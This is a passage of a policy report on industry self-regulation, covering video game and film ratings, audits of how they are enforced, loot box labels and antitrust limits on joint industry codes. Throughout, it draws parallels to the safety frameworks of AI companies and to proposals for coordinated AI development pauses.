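No law requires a rating, but ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that all console makers require one, as do some retailers and online stores. By 2006 most major retailers refused to sell unrated games.

Some retailers also refused to sell games rated AO, for adults only. The ESRB, as quoted by Game Developer, says this is the retailers' decision and that the board is "just here to accurately label product". But a publisher that receives an AO has a strong reason to cut scenes until the game qualifies for an M (ages 17 and over). At this one boundary, between M and AO, the rating works much like the old film and comics codes.

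Ratings were less common where these gatekeepers had no control. In a 2007 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that mobile game developers, who licensed their games to phone companies, often did not seek ratings.

### Hot Coffee

The ESRB's hardest test involved *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, then one of the most popular games ever released. Its developer, Rockstar Games, which was owned by the publisher Take-Two Interactive, had removed an unfinished sex scene but left the code on the disc, along with images of nude women.

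The FTC set out the dates in its complaint, *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006). The ESRB rated the game M in September 2004 without knowing about the scene. On 9 June 2005, two days after the PC version went on sale, an outside programmer posted a program called "Hot Coffee" that let players control the scene. An update two days later removed the female characters' clothes, and within weeks console players had found ways to reach the scene too. On 20 July the ESRB changed the rating from M to AO.

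The M and AO ratings differ by only a year in minimum age, but many national retailers stopped selling the game. Take-Two agreed not to contest the new rating and released a patch that disabled Hot Coffee. Retailers could put AO stickers on their copies or exchange them for a new edition without the scene, which kept the M rating. Take-Two put the cost of returns at $24.5 million, according to the FTC. This loss came from retailers' reaction to the new rating and was more than 24 times the largest fine the ESRB can impose.

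Take-Two had not clearly broken a published rule. The ESRB required publishers to disclose anything players could unlock with a cheat code, but its published requirements did not mention material players could reach only by modifying the game's code. The board closed this gap in July 2005 and introduced the $1 million fine afterwards.

The FTC accused the companies of deceiving consumers by advertising the M rating without disclosing that the discs held unrated sexual content. Under a settlement announced in June 2006, the companies had to disclose such content in future, stop misrepresenting ratings and set up a system for reviewing everything in a game before submitting it for a rating. They paid no fine because the FTC had no power to impose one for what they had done, but it could fine them up to $11,000 for each later violation of the settlement. The Washington Times (2006) quotes the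 Republican congressman Fred Upton saying this was not even "a slap on the wrist".

The FTC treated a misleading claim about a voluntary rating as ordinary consumer deception. It did not enforce the ESRB's own rules, which Take-Two may not have broken. In principle, the FTC could do the same to an AI company that misdescribed how it had applied its safety framework, but this is an inference from a settlement, and Take-Two never tested the theory in court.

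Vance later said in GamesIndustry.biz's *The ESRB* that the case "showed that the system worked". The ESRB acted against a leading company within six weeks, and the company accepted a large loss. But the board learned of the scene only because an outsider had taken the code apart, and Vance told Congress that no rating system could have found it before release. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model after its release, but not one that a company uses only internally.

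In 2006 the ESRB also changed the rating of another bestseller, *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, from T (for teenagers) to M, mainly because the game contained more blood and gore than its publisher had shown the raters.

Hot Coffee also revived the threat of regulation. In late 2005 Senator Hillary Clinton proposed fining shops that sold M-rated games to minors, and in 2006 Senator Sam Brownback introduced a bill to give the ESRB's raters access to complete games. Neither bill passed.

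### The Supreme Court's ruling in 2011

California passed a law in 2005 that banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to minors. The industry sued before the law took effect, and the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the First Amendment protects games as it protects books and films, and that the country had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. MTSU's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* quotes his remark that Grimm's fairy tales "are grim indeed". California therefore had to pass the strictest constitutional test by showing that its restriction on speech served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary.

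California lost at the U.S. Supreme Court partly because it had not shown that violent games harm minors and had left other violent entertainment, including Saturday morning cartoons, unrestricted. The state also argued that parents needed help, but the Court found that the industry's voluntary ratings already met most of that need. The law would also have restricted children whose parents did not object to the games. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result only because they found the law too vague, and they would have left open whether a more precise law could be constitutional.

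The ratings thus helped defeat a law that legislators had already passed, a benefit that the regulatory-threat model leaves out. But they were only one of several grounds against the law, which would probably have failed without them.

### Why the ratings outlasted the threat

After *Brown*, publishers had much less to fear from legislators. Under the regulatory-threat model, the ratings could then survive only if they imposed little burden or gained a new use.

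Ratings cost publishers little. bit-tech's *The Ratings Game* gives a fee of $2,000 to $3,000 for a boxed game, which is small for a large publisher. Few games risk losing access to shops, since Adults Only (AO) and the category for very young children together made up about 2 percent of ratings in 2005. Ratings can also allow companies to sell games with more violence. Nintendo had insisted on a version of *Mortal Kombat* without blood, but in 1994 it accepted the sequel uncut, with an improvised label for players aged 17 and over.

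Parents also say they use the ratings. In the ESRB's own surveys, 83 percent of parents knew about the ratings in 2006 and 74 percent used them regularly. In 2014, the figures were about 85 and 75 percent. Parents may exaggerate their use of ratings in surveys, especially if they want to seem careful. But a 2004 report by the Kaiser Family Foundation, which was independent of the industry, found that parents considered game ratings the most useful of the entertainment ratings.

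The large retail chains programmed their tills to remind staff to check customers' ages, and undercover shoppers found that shops became much stricter about enforcing the ratings over the 2000s.

Publishers probably get their games rated mainly because retailers and console makers require it. Low cost explains why publishers do not fight the ratings, but not why they get them. Many computer game publishers in the 1990s and many mobile developers in 2007 did not, although parents presumably cared about those games too. Coverage grew enormously after Google Play and other online stores adopted the ESRB's free questionnaire. Parents' use of ratings may be one reason these businesses keep requiring them, but it cannot be enough everywhere, since Apple and Valve, which run two of the largest stores, still did not use the questionnaire in 2022.

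The ratings' long survival is only modest evidence of durability, because most publishers have little to gain from breaking the rules. An AI company that reaches a capability threshold has more to gain from breaking its commitments, so it is more like a publisher facing an Adults Only (AO) rating than one receiving a Teen (T) rating.

### Labels for loot boxes

The ESRB was slower to act on loot boxes, which players buy to get random rewards. In October 2017 it said they were not gambling, because the player always receives something. The following month, players and some politicians criticized the loot boxes in Electronic Arts' *Star Wars Battlefront II*.

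In February 2018 Senator Maggie Hassan asked the ESRB to review its policy on loot boxes, which are paid items with randomized contents. Later that month the board announced an "In-Game Purchases" label for any game that sold extras for real money. Parents could not tell from the label whether a game sold loot boxes or only fixed items such as costumes. ESRB president Patricia Vance defended the broad wording, saying that most parents did not know what a loot box was.

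In May 2019 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban loot boxes in games aimed at minors. At an FTC workshop that August, the industry's trade association announced that Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo would require publishers to disclose the odds of winning each type of item. The ESRB added "Includes Random Items" to its label in April 2020. The questionnaire used to rate downloadable games now produces a similar notice, according to IARC, the international coalition that runs it.

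The original ratings took nine months, but a specific label for loot boxes took about two and a half years from the first protests. Part of the reason may be that Congress set no deadline this time. Loot boxes also bring in money long after a game is sold, and console makers usually take a share of what players spend, so they had less reason to hurry than in 1994. The 2020 label has no effect on a game's age rating. For example, Electronic Arts has sold random packs of players in football games rated E, for everyone.

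## Audits and measurements of film and game ratings

An industry can keep a rating system for decades and still apply it badly. Since 2000, a government agency and several academics have checked American film and game ratings. They sent children into shops, played games, counted shootings in films and looked for missing labels.

### Undercover shoppers

In June 1999 President Bill Clinton asked the Attorney General and the FTC to study how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013) recounts. For this study, the FTC recruited 13- to 16-year-olds to visit shops and cinemas without a parent and try to buy M-rated games, tickets to R-rated films, R-rated DVDs and music CDs with a Parental Advisory Label, which warns of explicit content. In the winter of 2010–11 they made more than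 260 attempts to buy each product, and the FTC divided these attempts among chains by market share.

The table covers six of the eight surveys and shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in each. The first three columns come from FTC (2003), and the others come from the FTC's 2011 and 2013 releases.

| Product | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85 | 78 | 69 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
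| Tickets to R-rated films | 46 | 48 | 36 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| CDs with the advisory label | 85 | 90 | 83 | 72 | 64 | 47 |

In the other two surveys, children succeeded in buying M-rated games 42 percent of the time in the winter of 2005–06 and 20 percent of the time in 2008. They could buy explicit CDs just as easily as M-rated games in 2000, but by 2012 they succeeded more than three times as often with the CDs as with the games.

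Several groups took credit for the improvement in games. ESRB's *FTC: ESRB Has Most Effective Ratings Enforcement* attributes it largely to a council of retailers that works with the board, and to the board's own twice-yearly undercover audits. A retail trade association credited the industry's spending on enforcement, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. David Walsh, who led the National Institute on Media and the Family, a campaign group, said in a statement printed by Worthplaying that the group's "consistent pressure" had played a significant role. All of them had a reason to claim credit, and their efforts overlapped too much to separate.

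The FTC found that in 2012 Target refused all 37 attempts by children to buy M-rated games but sold them R-rated DVDs in 51 percent of attempts. In the previous survey, Best Buy sold children games in 16 percent of attempts, DVDs in 32 percent and explicit CDs in 59 percent. Both chains evidently could refuse children when they wanted to, so the differences in sales rates must come from how they treated each product. The music label also gave cashiers less to enforce, since it warns of explicit content without stating an age.

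The rate of game sales to minors fell most steeply between 2003 and 2008. Legislators were putting pressure on game shops in particular, with California's law and Hillary Clinton's bill in 2005, which fits the regulatory-threat model. But between 2003 and 2012 the rate of sales to minors fell almost as much for R-rated DVDs as for games, by 51 percentage points compared with 56, so the threat to game shops cannot be the whole explanation.

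Sales to children also varied with the size of the retailer. Siliconera's *Video game retailers get a passing grade* reports that the 2005–06 survey covered 406 stores in 43 states. The FTC reported that national sellers let children buy M-rated games in 35 percent of attempts, compared with 63 percent for regional and local sellers. A national chain can change its policy in hundreds of shops at once. The last two surveys covered only chains, so part of the later fall may come from leaving out small local shops.

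The 2012 survey was conducted about a year after the Supreme Court struck down California's law in *Brown*, and it found shops refusing underage buyers as often as before. Shops had not relaxed as soon as the legal threat eased, but the series ended with that survey, so it doesn't show whether they relaxed later. It also covered only packaged games, when more and more players were downloading games instead.

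### Content missing from game labels

A shop can strictly enforce an inaccurate rating. The ESRB prints content descriptors, such as "Violence" or "Sexual Themes", next to the age rating, and researchers can check the descriptors by playing the game.

In *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, Haninger and Thompson (2004) identified 396 games rated T, for teenagers, and played a random sample of 81 for at least an hour each, recording violence, blood, sexual themes, profanity, drugs and gambling. According to GameSpot's *Study*, 94 percent of the 396 games carried a descriptor for violence, 15 percent for sexual themes and 14 percent for profanity. Jenkins (2004) reported in *Game Content Ratings Criticized* that almost half of the 81 games played contained something the box did not mention, such as profanity or sexual themes.

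Thompson, Tepichin and Haninger later repeated the exercise with a random quarter of the 147 M-rated games for the consoles of the time. They found unlisted content in 81 percent of the sampled games (Harvard Gazette (2006)).

How bad these numbers are depends on what a descriptor is for. The board left out a great deal if descriptors should list everything a parent might object to, but many of the omissions were harmless if descriptors should mention only what determined the age rating. A few swear words, for example, may not matter in a game already rated M for extreme violence. Neither study shows that the age ratings themselves were wrong. An hour of play covers only a small part of many games, however, so the researchers probably missed some unlisted content.

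### Rising violence in films with the same rating

A rating can keep its name while its standard changes. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota (2004) compared the ratings of films released between 1992 and 2003 with descriptions of their content on websites for parents. Later films tended to have more violence, sex and profanity than earlier films with the same rating, a trend they called "ratings creep".

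Priya Nalkur and colleagues (2010) coded the violence and sex in 855 popular films from 1950 to 2006, and found that the ratings screened out explicit sex more effectively than explicit violence. Violence increased, and much of the increase was in films rated PG-13. The film industry introduced this rating in 1984 to warn parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13, but the rating does not stop a child from buying a ticket.

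Brad Bushman and colleagues (2013) measured gun violence in 945 films, drawn from the 30 highest-grossing of each year from 1950 to 2012. They divided each film into five-minute segments and counted the segments in which a character fired a gun at someone. Gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, and by 2012 these films contained at least as much of it as R-rated ones.

Part of this increase may reflect what studios chose to make. A studio that wants teenagers to see an expensive action film has a reason to fill it with bloodless shootings and stay just inside the PG-13 limit. The number of shootings could then rise without any change in the limit. That explanation fits the findings of Nalkur and colleagues less well, because they coded how explicit the violence was.

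The standard could also have loosened without anyone intending it. If raters judge each film against recent films with the same rating, each slightly more violent film makes the next one look normal. The Frontier Model Forum warns of a similar drift in AI risk assessments.

### Milder ratings for studio films

Film ratings provide a better test than the Production Code of whether Hollywood's trade association favours its own members, because researchers can compare hundreds of films whose content outsiders have described.

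The current film rating board, CARA, has a potential conflict of interest. According to its *Classification and Rating Rules*, the studios' and cinema owners' associations set it up together, and it operates as an independent division of the studios' association.

*The Ratings Game: Asymmetry in Classification* (Waguespack and Sorenson, 2011) compared the ratings of films with the same amount of sex, violence and profanity. It found that films distributed by the association's members got milder ratings than independent films. Films by producers and directors who were more central in the industry also got milder ratings, while films by directors who had often made R-rated films got stricter ones.

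A study described by the Smith School of Business (2010) measured film content with scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website that describes films in detail for parents. A film with a moderate score of 12 might be twice as likely to get an R if an independent company distributed it. An R can cost a film revenue, since children account for about a third of film receipts.

There are at least three ways to explain the gap without favouritism:

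- **Unmeasured content.** A score cannot fully capture tone or context. Two films may have the same score for violence although one is a cartoonish adventure and the other a realistic drama about abuse. If independent companies distribute more of the harsher dramas, raters could treat everyone equally and still give independent films stricter ratings.
- **Experience.** Major studios submit films constantly and may know exactly which shots to cut. They could bring a film just under the limit while leaving its overall score almost unchanged.
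- **Selection.** Members must have their films rated, while independent companies need not, as Law Journal Newsletters (2011) explains. Those that expect an unfair rating can release their film without one and drop out of the comparison. This would probably make the measured gap too small, although nearly all films meant for American cinemas do get a rating.

There is therefore good evidence that independent films face a disadvantage, but weaker evidence that the board intends it. Waguespack and Sorenson rightly say that the disadvantage exists whatever causes it. An experienced studio could benefit from a rating system in this way even if every rater were honest, so this kind of capture is hard to remove by replacing the raters.

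### Missing loot box labels

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar who studies loot boxes, tested whether games that sold them carried the "Includes Random Items" label of 2020.

*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) began by comparing the ESRB with PEGI, its European counterpart, which had introduced an almost identical label on the same day. The boards disagreed on 40 of the 66 games that both had rated and at least one had labelled. In 35 of those 40, the ESRB had not applied the label.

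Most of these disagreements arose because the ESRB applied the label only to games it rated after April 2020, while PEGI had also invited publishers to label older ones. Xiao asked both boards about every disagreement and then did a fairer count, which found five failures among 31 games, four by the ESRB and one by PEGI. PEGI admitted its mistake, but the ESRB admitted only one of its four, for *Genshin Impact*. That game had gone unlabelled for more than two years, although paying for random characters is central to it. The ESRB told Xiao that its tests of released games focused on content that might affect the age rating or a content descriptor.

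The results were much worse for mobile games. Xiao checked a random sample of 100 games on the Google Play Store that earlier research had found to contain loot boxes, and only 29 had the label. Xiao then played the other 71 for up to an hour each and found loot boxes in all of them.

IARC, which runs the questionnaire for downloaded games, replied that the label had reached Google Play only in February 2022 and did not apply to games submitted earlier. It therefore admitted only three errors. Xiao then found 11 games released after that date without the label, and IARC answered that many of them had been submitted before then. IARC's defence relied on submission dates, which outsiders cannot check.

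IARC eventually agreed to label 79 of the 84 games that Xiao reported, but it did not label other old games, or even other versions of the same ones. *Castle Clash* had 15 entries in the store, and only the one Xiao reported received a label.

The exemption for older games also favored established companies, which could go on selling loot boxes without a warning while newcomers had to display one. Xiao suggests that competition authorities might take an interest. An AI framework would have a similar gap if it tested only new models while the company kept improving its old ones.

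### Britain's loot box principles

In July 2022 the British government decided to let the games industry regulate loot boxes itself, but said it would "not hesitate to consider legislative options" if protections did not improve. The national trade body, Ukie, published 11 principles a year later and gave companies until 18 July 2024 to comply.

Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain before and after that deadline. They played each game for an hour and found loot boxes in 83 games the first time and 81 the second.

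| Rule | Complied before deadline | Complied after deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose loot boxes on the app store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Disclose the odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Get a parent's consent before a minor can buy | 0% | 0% |

Ukie had objected in advance to the test of parental consent because it left out controls built into the phone, such as Apple's "Ask to Buy". Xiao and Lund answered that parents who use this feature usually see only a request to buy game currency, and cannot tell that the child will spend it on loot boxes. Counting games that turn away anyone who admits to being under 18 as compliant raises the rate after the deadline to only 12.5 percent. The test of the odds was also strict, since a game failed if it left out the odds for a single minor loot box. After the deadline, 63 percent of games gave the odds for at least one loot box.

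Xiao and Lund also tested enforcement. Three weeks before the deadline, they sent Ukie and the government a list of games that broke the disclosure rules, with screenshots. Ukie had threatened violators with removal from app stores, but only the stores could remove games. When the researchers checked again, none of the listed games had been removed, and none followed both disclosure rules.

Electronic Arts, Take-Two, Activision Blizzard King and Hutch Games all belonged to the group that designed the principles, yet each had at least one game that violated them. Companies do not necessarily follow rules they helped to write, although supporters of self-regulation often expect them to.

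Outside attention seems to have led some companies to disclose their loot boxes. Of the games that researchers had already examined, 28 percent disclosed them after the deadline, compared with none of the 13 examined for the first time. Thirteen games are too few to prove much, but some companies also added disclosures after Xiao complained to advertising regulators in Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands.

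Regulators and the industry have tightened the rules in 2026:

- **Advertising.** The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which is itself an industry body, warned publishers in its ASA's *Enforcement Notice Disclosure of loot boxes in app stores* that it would begin monitoring store pages on 26 May. Players should not have to open a long description to find the disclosure.
- **Age ratings.** PEGI began giving new games with paid random items a rating of 16 by default in June, as GamesMarket's *Lootboxes Now Automatically PEGI 16 in Changes Inspired by Germany* explains. In October it extended this to existing digital games, including those rated through IARC (Radar Digital's *PEGI 16*).
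- **A new plan.** On 4 December the government published a survey of more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children, in which 45 percent of the children had spent money on loot boxes. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) concludes that existing protections "have not been fully effective". Ukie agreed to lead the industry in carrying out a four-point plan that includes better age checks and duties to monitor and report.

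PEGI has dropped the kind of exemption for older games that Xiao criticised in 2023, though there is no evidence that the research caused the change. The plan is due in late January 2027, and the UK government says it will consider a law if progress is slow (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Loot Box Plan*). It made much the same threat in 2022, but no law followed despite four years of poor compliance, so companies may reasonably doubt the new warning.

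A law does not guarantee compliance either. In China, where the law required companies to disclose the odds, 95.6 percent of the leading iPhone games with loot boxes did so, compared with 64 percent in Britain under Apple's rules in 2021. But in Belgium, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still sold loot boxes in 2022, four years after the country in effect banned them. *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026) also found poor compliance with legal requirements in Taiwan. *Loot boxes are still rife in kids' mobile games*, published by Pearls and Irritations, points out that the maximum penalty under Australia's law is about $6,000, which is trivial for a game that earns millions. Companies have little reason to follow a law or a voluntary code if nobody checks or the penalty is tiny.

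### Access for outsiders

None of these researchers needed a company's permission. The FTC needed teenagers and money for their purchases, and Haninger and Thompson needed a games console. Anyone who doubted the results could watch the same films or download the same games. Xiao published screenshots, so the rating boards had to respond to evidence about particular games, and they corrected many of the labels.

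Some of the evidence the researchers needed was private. Xiao could not verify when companies had submitted their games, and Waguespack and Sorenson could compare the board's decisions but not observe how raters reached them.

Much of the evidence about AI models is private in the same way. Outsiders usually cannot test a version of a model without safety training or inspect the security around its weights, so people who score AI safety frameworks rely heavily on what the companies publish about themselves.

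## Court rulings on industry codes

An audit may reveal that a company broke its industry's code, but the company loses little unless someone acts on the finding. American law limits how competitors and officials can respond. Antitrust law restricts the penalties companies may agree to impose on each other, and the First Amendment limits how officials can push companies to adopt rules about speech. Courts have also stopped legislatures from turning private film ratings into law.

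### Seals and boycotts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", studying how each one affects competition in its industry. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as "illegal per se", without considering justifications.

Competitors who agree to shut out products that break their code may be running an illegal boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had unfairly refused its gas burner a seal of approval, and that member utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that such an arrangement would be illegal per se, even if it harmed only one small company. The film studios' 1934 agreement to release nothing without a seal worked in much the same way.

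A business that decides on its own to refuse a product faces less antitrust risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Each console maker can probably require an ESRB rating as long as it decides separately from the others.

In 1985, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the Supreme Court said that joint refusals to deal should be condemned automatically mainly when the group has market power or controls something its rivals need. This is a problem for industry codes, because a joint refusal works best as a penalty when companies need what is being refused.

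### The broadcasters' advertising limits

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), whose members included the three big networks and more than 500 stations, had run a Television Code since 1952. Subscribing stations accounted for an estimated 85 percent of television viewing in 1978. They could display a "Seal of Good Practice", which they lost if the NAB suspended them.

In June 1979 the Justice Department sued over three sets of advertising rules. Judge Harold Greene ruled on them in March 1982 in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982).

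| Subject | Main limit for network-affiliated stations | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising time | 9.5 minutes an hour in prime time, 16 at other times | Trial needed |
| Interruptions | Generally four an hour in prime time | Trial needed |
| Several products in one commercial | Not allowed in commercials shorter than 60 seconds | Illegal per se |

Under the multiple-product rule, a company promoting two products had to buy a full minute even if 30 seconds would have been enough, which could add more than $100,000 to the cost on a popular network programme. Greene found that this artificially raised demand for advertising time, and therefore its price. The rule was hardest on small businesses, which could not use part of a 30-second commercial to launch a second product. Greene based the decision on these effects and did not treat the rule as a boycott.

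The government argued that the limits on advertising time and interruptions were also illegal per se because they restricted supply. Greene disagreed because broadcasting was an unusual industry. Airtime was limited, and stations had to serve the public interest to keep their licences, so they might not have sold more advertising even without the code. A trial would have to establish whether the code affected prices.

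The association also lost on its main defences:

- **The code was voluntary.** Greene pointed to the association's monitoring programme and to an official's remark that the power to expel stations had "its own inhibiting value".
- **Viewers benefited from fewer commercials.** The Supreme Court had ruled in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Only Congress can make that exception.
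- **Government had endorsed the code.** Greene found that general praise for self-regulation did not amount to approval of particular rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed the stations, had commented favourably on the time limits, and Greene left the effect of those comments for the trial.

The case settled before trial. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982), which approved the settlement that November, the association cancelled all three sets of rules without admitting anything. It also agreed not to adopt or even suggest similar limits for ten years. Each station could still limit its own advertising, and broadcasters could still lobby together for a law.

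The settlement did not affect the code's standards for programmes, but the association abolished the rest of the code in early 1983. It may have decided that any joint code was now a legal risk. The FCC was also moving towards deregulation under President Reagan, so broadcasters had less to fear from dropping their own rules, as the regulatory-threat model predicts.

In *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, former FCC chairman Newton Minow and law professor Martha Minow call the government's opposition to an advertising cap a missed opportunity, while conceding that self-regulation tends to favour established companies. Their regret is understandable, but no court ever ruled that a cap on advertising minutes was illegal. There is some evidence that the broadcasters had mixed motives. Their association's manual described self-regulation as a support for "sales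 departments' revenue producing", and a limit that viewers liked could have let stations charge more for each minute.

### Family viewing and government pressure

In 1975 the association added a "family viewing" rule to its code, which reserved the early evening for programmes suitable for the whole family. Congress had been pressing the FCC to do something about sex and violence on television, and the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, had urged network executives to act. Writers, directors and actors sued because the rule restricted the programmes they could make.

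In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (Ferguson, 1976), Judge Warren Ferguson ruled for the guild in its challenge to the television code's family viewing rule. He found that the networks, the FCC and the National Association of Broadcasters had jointly agreed to let the code's review board "act as a national board of censors", and that the FCC had violated the First Amendment by pressuring broadcasters into the rule. Each broadcaster could still choose family viewing for itself.

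In 1979 a federal appeals court vacated the ruling because the FCC should have considered the complaint first. The court did not decide whether the pressure had been unconstitutional. In 1983 the FCC concluded that its officials had done nothing improper, but it was judging the conduct of its own former chairman. The 1976 opinion is therefore not a binding precedent, but it remains a detailed account of how officials can shape a voluntary code.

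The Supreme Court later gave clearer guidance in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), holding that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech. Self-regulation often depends on a threat, so the kind of threat matters. Senator Lieberman openly proposed a law on video game ratings that Congress could debate and courts could review, whereas Wiley dealt privately with companies whose licences the FCC controlled.

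It is unclear how far this limit would protect AI companies. Official pressure on a company to change what its model says about politics would probably raise a First Amendment problem, but a demand for better protection of model weights probably would not.

### Private ratings and the law

After the film industry introduced ratings in 1968, some legislators wrote them into law. In 1970 a federal court struck down a Pennsylvania law that used the ratings to restrict which previews cinemas could show with family films. The court found that the industry's rating board had no defined standards. The same year, another federal court blocked an ordinance in Kenosha, Wisconsin, that used the ratings to keep minors out of certain films.

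These laws let a private board decide what was illegal. States may keep some sexual material from minors, but only under legal tests that the board had no duty to apply. A film could receive a strict rating for language or violence that the Constitution protected. In 2006, five years before the Supreme Court decided *Brown*, Minnesota passed a law that would have fined children $25 for buying or renting games rated M or AO, but courts blocked it.

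Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and it gave the industry's age ratings legal force. Since July 2012, it has been an offence for shops to sell a boxed game rated PEGI 12, 16 or 18 to anyone below that age. PEGI began as a private industry system, but the government designated a British body, the Video Standards Council, to apply PEGI's criteria under statute. The council can also refuse to classify a game, which makes the game illegal to sell.

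American governments may have more freedom to borrow private rules for AI, at least where those rules cover security or testing rather than speech. California's AI law, for example, requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves.

### Joint promises in AI

The existing frontier safety frameworks raise few antitrust problems, because each company writes its own. A company that weakens a promise it made alone cannot fairly blame antitrust law. Antitrust becomes a harder problem when companies make promises to each other, as they might if each would lose too much by slowing down alone.

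Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for coordinated pauses. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger. Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

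| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| The companies sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |

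Felstead argues that the features that make a pause credible also make it easier to prosecute. Companies need to know when to stop, how to check on each other and what happens to a violator. Written rules on these points are good evidence of an agreement among competitors.

A joint refusal to supply developers could be just as risky. If the main cloud computing companies agreed not to rent computing power to developers without an adequate safety framework, they would resemble the gas utilities in *Radiant Burners*, especially if they also developed AI models. Each company could more safely set its own conditions, as console makers do, although one with monopoly power might still face a separate legal challenge.

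Safety is a weak defence for such agreements. The engineers in the 1978 case had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who never bought the product. That is possible, but few company lawyers would want to rely on it, because a company that loses an antitrust suit may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

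Companies have better defences for other kinds of cooperation. They can jointly ask the government for regulation and obey a law that requires them all to pause. They can also argue that shared research or a testing standard helps competition, in which case a court would probably apply the rule of reason. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) proposes mostly this kind of cooperation, including joint work on research problems and more outside oversight, none of which requires competitors to hold back a product together.

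### The dispute over an exemption

Companies have had little official guidance on where these limits lie. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) requested a "safe harbour", meaning conduct the agencies promise not to challenge, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center recommended the rule of reason for joint safety testing. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted to restore an old safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of up to 20 percent. This would probably not help the leading AI developers, because their combined share is likely to be much higher.

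In July 2026, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the bill would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address certain serious risks, including help with weapons, loss of human control, and foreign companies' use of a model's answers to train copies of it. A company would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for this purpose. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and the department could still ask a court to block the delay.

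This would go further than the 1994 video game bill, which exempted talks about ratings but did not exempt boycotts. The Just Security article favours the new bill, which its writers helped to shape. It argues that guidance from federal agencies would not be enough, because it would not stop lawsuits by customers or under state law.

Customers soon brought such a lawsuit. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI responded publicly the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They alleged that the companies had agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition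 would require, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to any company slowing down on its own.

To win, subscribers would have to show that the companies made an agreement. The companies' public support for a slowdown may not prove one. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), even a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour.

Officials have been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes the personal opinion of FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar view within the administration, that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. Hanley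 and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

Some lawyers and executives think the companies already have enough freedom to work together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin such work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts, found that most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

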